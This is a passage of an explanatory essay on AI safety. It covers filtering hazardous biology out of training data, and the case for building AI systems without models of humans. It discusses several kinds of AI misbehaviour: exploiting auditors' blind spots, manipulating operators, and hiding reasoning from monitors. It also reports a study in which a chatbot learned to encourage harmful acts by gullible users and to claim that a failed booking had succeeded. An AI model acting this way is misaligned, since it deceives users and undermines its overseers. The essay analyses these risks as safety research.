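The open-book test is easy by design, and it mostly measures reading comprehension. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the dangerous passage, a person could use the same tool without the model, so the model adds little. That argument is good where a single abstract gives the answer, but less convincing where the answer is scattered over many papers or a novice wouldn't recognise it. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) mentions that web browsing had substantially improved models' scores on biological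 risk tests in the company's earlier work. None of these studies made the most informative comparison, which would be between novices with a search engine and novices who also have a filtered model that can search.

A developer can also control what the model can look up. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a database of sensitive biology only when it is working for a trusted user. The model's ability to use whatever it reads, otherwise a weakness, then lets one model serve both trusted users and everyone else. This works for documents that the developer holds. For the open web, the developer would have to screen search results while the user waits, and would again face the problem of recognising harmful text.

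### Published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer screen how people use the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, for two open-weight models released in 2025, acknowledges that the company cannot add safeguards or revoke access after release. Any safeguard built into the weights therefore has to hold for as long as people use the model, even as computing gets cheaper and training methods improve.

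The computing cost of fine-tuning is too low to deter anyone serious, so any deterrent has to come from the difficulty of assembling the training material. O'Brien and colleagues think this could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take considerable help from experts. If so, filtering mainly stops novices. That is still very useful, because novices would gain the most from a knowledgeable assistant. An expert who could assemble the material already knows much of what the model would provide.

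But only one person has to pay to restore a model, because others can download the result. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models, with the refusals trained away. If someone spent 50,000 dollars restoring a filtered model and 1,000 people downloaded it, the cost would come to 50 dollars each, and none of them would need any skill. The fine-tuning experiments can't establish how likely this is, because it depends on whether the people able to restore a model would want to share it and whether hosting sites would remove it.

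OpenAI tried to measure the worst case before it released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to be as good as possible at biology, with access to a web browser. Refusals fell to nearly zero without a loss of general ability. On four internal biology tests, the trained model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one and lower on the other three. On outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies the risks of biotechnology, it about matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than a leading open-weight model with browsing. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, the point at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

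OpenAI had filtered the pretraining data of gpt-oss for hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related datasets. To see what the halving did, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been reduced in this way. The two did about equally well on biology. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may therefore not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology, though they did not test this. The comparison provides little evidence about stricter filtering, since a model trained on half of a large collection of biology text has still seen a lot of biology. If gpt-oss was safe to release, that was because its abilities were limited, and there is no sign that missing knowledge contributed.

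The decision to release it also rested on a comparison with other open-weight models, some of which were already about as capable on most of the biology tests. This reasoning is fair up to a point, since an attacker will choose whichever model is most useful. It also means one developer's filtering achieves little while an equally capable unfiltered model is free to download.

### Systems that can work out what is missing

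A sufficiently capable system might recover hazardous knowledge without a search tool or fine-tuning. Scientists originally worked it out from more general knowledge, and a model that retains that general knowledge might do the same.

Results in mathematics make this harder to dismiss than it was a year ago. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's latest models, mentions in passing that the proof came via Claude and is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. There was no known proof for a model to copy, so the earlier experiments on inference, in which models combined scattered clues about a city or a coin, are a poor guide to the limit of what a strong model can derive.

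Still, mathematics is the most favourable case. Everything needed for a proof follows from the axioms, and a proof checker can immediately verify each step, so a system can easily make thousands of attempts. Much of biology, by contrast, consists of facts about how particular organisms happen to behave. Reasoning can suggest which possibility is likely, but often only an experiment can settle the question. Laboratory work also involves practical skills that scientists seldom write down. This is also conjecture, but a model with a gap in its knowledge could probably reconstruct general principles more easily than measured facts.

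The evidence from biology is thin and disputed. Kovac's *AI just created a virus not found in nature* (August 2026) reported that bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) designed with the genome model Evo 2 worked better than expected in laboratory tests. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (2026), eukaryote, a pseudonymous blogger with some academic background in bacteriophages, disputes that such viruses are really new. The post compares the work with fine-tuning a language model on thousands of poems, including many copies of one famous poem, and then asking for a poem on the same subject with the same opening. If this is right, the result depended on close relatives of the viruses in the training data, which a filter would remove.

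OpenAI has begun to test abilities that bear on the question. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Another asks the model to invent methods for computational biology and grades their novelty separately from their accuracy. OpenAI's stated reason is that scientific creativity could open up dangerous lines of research that are hard to foresee. Both tests measure how far a model can go beyond existing knowledge, but the model has presumably read most of that knowledge. A direct test would leave one technical subject out of the training of a model as capable as the current leaders, then measure how much of that subject it could reconstruct with plenty of time to reason. No such experiment seems to have been published.

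When Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues presented GRAM, the method with removable modules, in July 2026, someone asked them whether it would still be useful once models can keep learning and re-derive whatever is missing. They replied that it would, and that filtering would be too. Suppose a user feeds a filtered model a large amount of virology and the model works out something dangerous from it. With a closed model, the developer can monitor that material and step in before the answer appears. The user also has to pay for the model to read millions of words, which an unfiltered model would not need.

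Filtering should make misuse easier for a monitor to detect, although nobody has measured by how much. A user can ask a knowledgeable model a short, ambiguous question, but would have to give a filtered model a long and conspicuous supply of material, so a monitor that catches the second may miss the first.

The reply covers only part of the question, because it deals with knowledge in the prompt, which disappears when the conversation ends. A model that kept learning would store new knowledge in its weights, making it available to later users. The developer would then have to filter everything the model learns from after release, including its own reasoning. Monitoring also doesn't help with published weights. If a downloaded model could reliably rebuild a missing subject on its own, filtering would only delay its users and add to their computing costs.

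### What developers do now

The clearest examples of filtering come from specialised biological models. EvolutionaryScale left viral proteins out of the training data for the open version of its protein model ESM3, and the Arc Institute left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the data for Evo 2. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the protein experiments by Maiwald and colleagues, notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason it is safe to publish weights. Filtering is a weak justification on its own, because retraining took so few resources in those experiments.

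Developers of general chatbots disclose much less. OpenAI says it filtered the data for gpt-oss with the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear filters it had built for GPT-4o. It describes its filtering for GPT-5, a closed model, only in general terms, and as a precaution it still treated the model's reasoning version as having reached the High threshold in biology. Anthropic has published its experiments with filtering and with GRAM, but says it has not used GRAM in any Claude model. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mention filtering for harmful content, but none explains precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for their study, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that the companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it". She attributes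 the secrecy to competition and copyright concerns.

Whatever the companies filter, their best models contain a lot of knowledge about dangerous biology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers the model that OpenAI released in November 2026. The model answered about 61% of questions correctly on a test of practical virology, compared with 21.6% for human experts. This score excludes questions the model refused to answer, so it measures the model's knowledge rather than what the public can get from it.

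Two layers of protection keep hazardous knowledge from users. Training teaches the model to refuse, and separate classifiers scan the conversation and block dangerous content. SecureBio tested the layers separately on a set of hazardous tasks.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Share of hazardous tasks refused or blocked |
|---|---|
| Early version, biology classifiers off | 2.1% |
| Updated version, biology classifiers off | 100% |
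| Versions with full production safeguards | 100% |

OpenAI's earlier models had refused all of these tasks without help from the classifiers. These refusals had almost disappeared in the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI restored them after SecureBio reported the problem. The system arguably worked, since outside testers found the fault before release and the classifiers would have blocked the tasks anyway. But the episode also shows that refusals can disappear between versions while the knowledge stays, leaving only the classifiers to block such tasks.

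Classifiers also fail, sometimes for administrative reasons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in which they were not running on conversations with Anthropic's contractors. A later search with a Claude model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the model. Staff read the other 62 and found no clear misuse, though Anthropic admits that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its suppliers. A model without the hazardous knowledge would have been safe even with the classifiers off.

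Refusals can also leak information. Shumailov and colleagues point out that when a model declines to discuss one substance but readily discusses others, a malicious user can infer which one to look into.

### The cost to biology and medicine

Scientists want this knowledge, which gives developers a strong reason to keep it. In October 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* for a model built for the life sciences, with tests in medicinal chemistry and genomics. The safeguards listed include "trust-based access", which suggests that OpenAI prefers to control who uses this expertise rather than train a model without it.

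A broader filter removes more harmless science along with the hazardous knowledge. Rathi and Radford filtered out medicine as a whole, which left their models unsuitable for hospital use. Chen and colleagues used a much narrower filter and saw no significant loss on harmless tests, but it removed only a third of what the model knew about the harmful questions. When they made the filter more aggressive, the model's performance fell mainly in ordinary chemistry and biology.

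*Deep Ignorance* had the best combination of the two, with scores near chance on one version of the hazardous questions and no visible loss of general ability. It is unclear how far that result carries over to the models that scientists use. O'Brien and colleagues tested small models on multiple-choice questions, including some from school and college biology. A model can pass those and still be useless to someone developing a vaccine, who needs the kind of detail that a filter for dangerous virology would remove. They also warn that their filters discarded a lot of data and may have had effects that standard tests don't detect. Circuit breaking has a similar drawback, because a model that can't answer questions about a virology paper in front of it is no use to a virologist.

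A narrower filter can spare some valuable research. Evo 2's filter kept bacteriophages in the training data, and the designs that Kovac describes could lead to treatments for infections that antibiotics no longer cure. But useful data cannot always be separated from hazardous data this easily.

The loss of this knowledge would also affect few people, since most chatbot users never ask about advanced virology. The danger comes from a handful of users whom the developer can't identify. The developer of a closed model could therefore give the public a filtered version and give vetted laboratories either a version with the missing knowledge restored or access to a restricted database. This would be somewhat less convenient for the laboratories, and researchers outside well-known institutions might struggle to get approval. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't make such exceptions.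 Everyone who downloads the filtered model gets the same gaps, so a virologist would have to do the retraining that the filter was meant to discourage.

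## Keeping models of humans out of AI systems

Some AI safety researchers have argued for building advanced systems without models of humans, partly because a system that can't predict people would struggle to deceive them. Most chatbot users would never notice if the system lacked knowledge of advanced virology, but nearly all of them rely on its model of people, because it has to interpret vague requests and judge what sort of answer would help.

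Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) make the main case in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approving a proposal after a brief review. Models of humans predict the results of those procedures. The better a system predicts approval, the more easily it can win approval for something that people would reject if they understood it.

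### The case against human models

Suppose a city wants an advanced AI system to design its mass transit network. The planners run the system in isolation on data from an invented city, then from stranger invented cities. Each time it produces a sensible-looking design with supporting arguments and statistics. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether the planners should trust it with the real city depends partly on whether it models humans. If it doesn't, a design that looks good probably is good, but otherwise the design may look good because the system has learned what planners like to see.

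Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Let g be the share of the system's designs that are good, a the chance that a good design passes inspection, and b the chance that a bad one does. Then

P(good | passes) = g·a / (g·a + (1 − g)·b).

Suppose half of the designs are good, and 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones pass inspection. Then 90% of the designs that pass are good. If the system's knowledge of the planners raises the share of bad designs that pass from 10% to 60%, only 60% of the designs that pass are good. The same knowledge might help the system design better networks, but the share of good designs would have to rise from 50% to about 86% to make up for the weaker inspection.

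Leaving out human models doesn't fully solve this problem. If the planners reject every design they dislike and have engineers adjust the system until the planners are satisfied, this process still selects for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this to matter less, because it happens only between versions of the system, whereas a system that models humans can select for approval all the time. They compare this to the difference between studying a subject before an exam and studying only past exam papers.

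They also worry about mistakes in building the system. A developer might intend a limited task but accidentally build a system that pursues a goal without limit. They would rather that goal were something abstract, such as solving puzzles, because if it referred to human preferences, one reversed sign could make the system work towards what people least want. A good psychological model would also help a faulty system hide its activities, exploit security holes that people overlook, or manipulate its operators. Others could blackmail even a system that correctly cares about human values by threatening the things people value.

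Predicting people in enough detail might also create something with experiences of its own, which the system could mistreat. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this "mind crime". Because people pursue goals, a system that predicts them might also run a subsystem that pursues goals the developer never intended. Kumar and Garrabrant think human models make this last problem only slightly more likely.

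Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, accepts the point about manipulation but finds most of the other arguments weak. He thinks losing an independent audit matters far less than whether the developer's method produces a well-behaved system. Nobody can blackmail a system by threatening human values it doesn't care about, but he would still much rather have a system that cares about them.

In a 2021 conversation with Shah, Garrabrant gave a reason that he considered stronger than any in the original post. He argued that helpful and manipulative reasoning about people are so similar that someone watching a system's internals might never tell them apart. Distinguishing reasoning about physics from reasoning about people should be much easier. If the system has no legitimate need to reason about people, its overseers can treat any such reasoning as a warning.

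### Two related proposals

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a version of this idea called STEM AI. A developer would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools that inspect its internal workings to check that it models nothing else. Hubinger suggested that solving such problems could bring large economic and medical benefits. But he considered it a serious drawback that a system barred from modeling people can't help make AI do what people want. It could speed up the development of dangerous technology, including more powerful AI, without making any of it safer. It might also create other systems that do model people.

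Paul Christiano considered hiding information about humans for a narrower purpose, which was to help an AI system learn to answer questions honestly. If a developer rewards answers that human judges accept, the system may learn to answer honestly or to predict what a judge would say, and the two differ whenever the judges are wrong. If the system knew little about people, honesty might be easier to learn. Christiano decided that this was probably not a good solution, because human-made objects reveal how people think and the training answers show how people see the world. He was also uneasy about relying for safety on hiding a fixed set of facts from a system that keeps getting better at working things out.

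### How much has to be absent

These arguments require different things to be missing from the system. For example, the transit system could retain a single fact about the planners, that they never check the night buses, and use it when designing. A different system could contain a detailed model of human psychology but never use it.

| Argument | What has to be absent | One blind spot, in use | A detailed human model, not in use |
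|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Any effect of the judges' mistakes on the output | Defeats the argument | Leaves it intact |
| Manipulation | Usable skill at influencing people | Mostly leaves it intact | Defeats it if a fault or further training brings the skill into use |
| Blackmail and reversed values | A goal that refers to human values | Leaves it intact | Leaves it intact unless the goal comes to refer to the model |
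| Simulated minds and unexpected agents | A running computation of that kind | Leaves it intact | Leaves it intact |
| Monitoring | Reasoning about people during ordinary work | Weakens it | Leaves it intact if overseers would notice the model coming into use |

Knowing that nobody checks the night buses is enough for the system to spoil the audit, because it can cut them to make every design look cheaper and faster. But this fact wouldn't help it persuade an engineer to give it internet access, and storing the fact doesn't create a mind that could suffer. The unused psychological model leaves the audit sound, because nothing in the design depends on the planners' mistakes, but a single fault could make the system good at manipulation.

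The audit tests whether the output would have been different if the judges had made different mistakes. If the planners had checked the night buses and overlooked the fares, a system with no information about the planners would have produced the same design. Deeb and Roger similarly define unlearning by comparing a model's weights with those it would have if an organisation had been founded in a different year. Nobody can retrain a system in a world where humans are different, a problem raised in a discussion of Christiano's proposal. But a developer could test part of the idea by creating two panels of artificial judges with different blind spots, training one system with each panel, and checking whether the designs differ.

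Suppression would be enough to prevent simulated minds from suffering if it were reliable, because a model of a person that never runs can't suffer. It prevents manipulation only while nothing restores the system's ability to manipulate people, so the speed of relearning matters a great deal.

The argument from monitoring is the easiest to undermine by accident. If developers penalise a system whenever their tools detect reasoning about people, they repeat adversarial debiasing on a larger scale. The tools might then detect no such reasoning only because the system has learned to hide it.

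### Traces of people in technical data

Kumar and Garrabrant recognise that even abstract tasks contain information about the people who set them. They call what a system learns from that information an *implicit human model*. A transit network is for passengers, so it is hard to describe the task without describing people. Puzzles reflect what their designers find difficult or interesting. A physics textbook shows which problems its authors cared about, which mistakes they expected from students, and the order in which people find the ideas easiest to learn.

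The earlier experiments give good reason to expect a system to pick up such traces. Elazar and Goldberg's tweet encoder represented the writers' race even though the sentiment labels were balanced so that race didn't help predict them. Of the three causes of failure described earlier, redundancy in the data is the main obstacle here, because almost everything people make contains some information about people.

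Chess provides a clear example that involves no ordinary writing. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a network with 50 million weights, starting from random values, to predict the next character in the records of 16 million online games. The network was trained only on lists of moves. A linear probe could tell whether the player with White was weak (rated below 1550) or strong (rated above 2050) with 90.5% accuracy. The same probe reached 69.3% on a network with random weights, so about 21 points of its accuracy came from what the network had learned.

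The network also used this estimate. When Karvonen added a direction for high skill to the network's representations, it won 43.2% of games that began from scrambled positions, up from 16.7%. In ordinary games, subtracting the direction reduced its win rate from 69.6% to 11.9%. The network had learned to estimate how good a player was because this helped it predict the player's next move. This estimate is a model of a human, though one far too narrow to be useful for manipulation.

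An earlier experiment of the same kind used randomly generated games of Othello, which have no players whose skill a network could estimate. Kumar and Garrabrant expect a system trained in a computer-generated environment to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video made by people. Choosing data that people didn't produce therefore seems more promising than filtering information about people out of human-made data.

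### How much ordinary text reveals

Filtering people out of text looks close to hopeless. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight personal attributes, including location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, judged against labels the researchers had assigned after reading the profiles. GPT-4 inferred that one commenter lived in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre common there. Even after commercial anonymisation tools removed explicit personal details, models could still infer many attributes from dialect and context.

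Newer systems can often work out who the writer is. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents web search and descriptions of 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News, with names and other direct identifiers removed. The agents correctly identified 226 users (67%), and 90% of the identifications they made were correct. All the users had publicly linked their professional profiles, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous. The agents also identified 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews, as far as the researchers could verify by hand.

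Data can reveal a person's traits even if that person didn't write it. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) found that language models could infer traits such as education and employment from the adverts someone had been shown, at least as well as human judges could. Income was difficult for both to infer.

The models in these studies had already learned about people from enormous amounts of text, so the results don't measure how much a system trained on filtered text would learn. They do show that removing explicit statements about people leaves plenty of evidence about them in place, and that a filter designed by human readers will miss connections a model can use.

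### No forget set for humans

To make a model unlearn Korean, a developer can use Korean text as the forget set. Nobody has a forget set for "humans", and it is hard to say what should go in one. If it included everything written by or for people, almost no text would be left for the retain set. A narrower set, such as novels and psychology papers, would leave out emails, product reviews and code comments, which also contain information about people.

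Checking whether removal had worked would be just as difficult. A classifier could be trained to extract facts about people from the system's representations, but with enough training it might learn those facts itself. With little training, it might miss facts that the system stored in an unfamiliar form. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by using facts that can't be inferred from one another, but facts about human behaviour are closely connected.

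The system's behavior could also be misleading. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a chess network that predicts which move a human player of a given strength would make. They chose positions where it predicted a serious mistake at the lowest strength settings and the best move at the highest. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, were about 96% accurate on average at every setting. When the researchers retrained only the last layer, which contains 8.2% of the network's weights, the network chose the best move in 82.8% of new positions at the lowest settings, up from 14.4%.

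Some of that gain could have come from the retraining itself, since it used the correct moves. But most of the gain remained when the researchers retrained the layer using only the network's representations at the highest setting. So the network still had the knowledge when it played like a beginner. This knowledge was about chess, not people, but a system that seems naive about people could also have knowledge that its behavior doesn't show.

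### Training on restricted data

No published experiment appears to have tested the proposal by training a capable model without information about people and then measuring what it can predict about them. Several recent projects have restricted or altered training data in other ways. The models trained on text from before 1931 or 1914 lack modern knowledge, but their training text contains a great deal about people. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announces a competition to train language models on no more than 10 million or 100 million words. Its organisers removed toxic text from this year's dataset but did not try to remove text about people. In *Social Priors* (2026), researchers changed how training documents describe the users of AI systems, which changes what a model learns about people but does not prevent it from learning about them.

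*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) comes closest to using a dataset without people. Its largest model has 3.08 billion weights and was trained only on computer-generated mathematics. According to the paper, the models have no abilities outside their narrow subject. This limitation is what we would expect under the proposal, but it is also the main worry about it. A useful test would need a system that can do valuable scientific work and was trained without any human-written text.

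The recent successes of AI in mathematics make Hubinger's hopes for scientific AI more plausible, but they aren't evidence that it could work without human models. Those successes have come largely from language models trained on vast amounts of human writing.

### Feedback as relearning

If a developer managed to train a system without models of humans, they would probably then make it useful by asking people to rate its answers and training it to get better ratings. Those ratings are data about people, so training on them could teach the system what the developer had filtered out, just as fine-tuning can restore a skill that unlearning suppressed.

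A small amount of information might be enough to spoil an audit. A yes-or-no rating carries at most one bit, and identifying one blind spot among 1,000 possible ones takes about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000), so ten well-chosen ratings could in principle be enough. Real ratings are inconsistent and not chosen for this purpose, so a system would need many more, but developers collect them in large numbers. Learning general human psychology from ratings alone would take far more data, so feedback would undermine the argument about audits long before it undermined the argument about manipulation.

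A system that gets good ratings doesn't necessarily have a human model. It may have learned a habit that works on most people, such as flattering everyone, which requires no prediction about anyone in particular. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give conditions under which success does require a predictive model. They consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each with up to n steps, and whose chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain situation leads to a certain result. From the agent's choices alone, one can calculate an estimate of P whose error is at most

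√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, the error is at most about 0.1. The method has the agent choose between two goals that it can't pursue together. Its first action shows which one it is more likely to achieve, and enough of these choices narrow down the probability. An agent that can steer people in its environment through many kinds of long plan must contain a model of how they respond.

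The theorem assumes that the agent can see its environment completely, that the environment's rules never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. People don't fit these assumptions well, since nobody can return a user to the state they were in before a conversation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of these assumptions and extends the result to less general agents.

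Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent optimizes only the immediate result of its next action, one can learn nothing useful about the probabilities from its choices, even if they are perfect. A chatbot that learns to get a good rating for each separate answer is closer to this case. Its success doesn't prove that it has a model of humans, though it may have one.

### A chatbot that learned whom to manipulate

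One way to tell whether a system has a model of humans or just a general habit is to check whether it treats different people differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the chatbot version of Llama 3 on feedback from simulated users. These users were played by other language models, which gave each reply a thumbs up or down. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more of what the users had liked.

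The original chatbot behaved well in almost all the test situations. But within a few rounds, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit theft, because these users rewarded encouragement. In another task, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

The researchers then made most of the simulated users in the therapy conversations reward good advice. Only a minority, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, still rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when this group was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise and manipulate its members while giving everyone else suitable advice. Flattering everyone would have lowered its ratings from the other 98%. Its behaviour depended on predicting how a particular user would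 respond, so it was using a simple human model.

On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than the original. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, and using a language model to remove problematic conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The chatbot had been trained on a great deal of human text before the experiment began, so it didn't have to learn from ratings what a gullible person sounds like. Feedback taught it to exploit what it had already learned. A system trained without models of humans would have to learn this first, and nobody seems to have tested how much feedback that would take. The users were also simulated, and real people may reward harmful advice less predictably.

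A developer could avoid much of this problem by rewarding results that a computer can check, such as a valid proof or a bridge that stands up in a simulation. But many safety researchers also want people to judge how a system reaches its answers, because dangerous reasoning can produce a good result. In their 2021 conversation, Garrabrant and Shah agreed that such judgements would give the system much more information about people. For a physics system, Shah guessed that it might be ten times as much, though he said he had made up the number. Leaving out these judgements would reduce the risk of manipulation, but the system might then learn to reason in ways that no human overseer understands.

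### Is the approach worth pursuing?

Shah's main objection is that AI systems can do too little useful work without human models. A system could behave in an enormous number of ways, and each bit of information about what people want rules out half of them. The most useful systems will have the most information of this kind, enough to model people. Removing this information would limit what a system can do, and developers who kept it would have better products.

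This objection is strongest for assistants and weaker for narrow technical tools. Shah's own example of advanced scientific work that needs no model of humans was AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Some of the information Shah describes would also do no harm to an audit. Designing a transit system requires knowing how far passengers will walk, but not which faults the planners overlook. A developer could supply the first fact as a number and try to withhold the second, but a system that learns from human approval would receive both together.

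But it is difficult to express everything that matters as numbers. If the planners forget to mention night buses, a system with no human model may cut them because it has no instruction to keep them. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that such omissions are common and are one reason researchers want AI systems to learn human preferences. Keeping human models out protects against designs that exploit the planners' mistakes, but omissions like this one can still lead to bad designs.

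Garrabrant sees a small but real chance that systems without human models could do enough to make the arrival of advanced AI safe. He argues for pursuing the approach because it is neglected. The best-known safety methods use human judgements, so if human models turn out to be the dangerous part, researchers will have few alternatives ready. Shah considers the mainstream methods more than a hundred times as likely to work and would not put resources into the alternative. They disagree largely because Shah expects people to become fairly good at detecting manipulation inside a system and Garrabrant doesn't.

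Shah agreed that a scientific system somewhat more capable than people would probably be safer if it knew nothing about them, since it would be poorly prepared to deceive anyone. He was much more worried about far more capable systems. If such a system sought more resources, it would have a reason to study people, and it might learn quickly. Leaving out information about people would then cause only a short delay.

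For systems below that level, weakening the human model may still be worthwhile. Skill at manipulation comes in degrees, and a system that knows only how far people walk and when they travel is less dangerous than one that has read millions of private conversations. Shah prefers to think of human modelling as a scale, and he supports directing AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. Developers can do that without removing all information about people.

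Kumar and Garrabrant are less comfortable with such compromises. They argue that developers should model humans very well if doing so is a good idea, and avoid it altogether if it is a bad one. Their argument is reasonable for audits, because a crude model learned from ratings might capture what people approve of but little of what they want, which is the worst combination for planners who can rely only on their own judgement.
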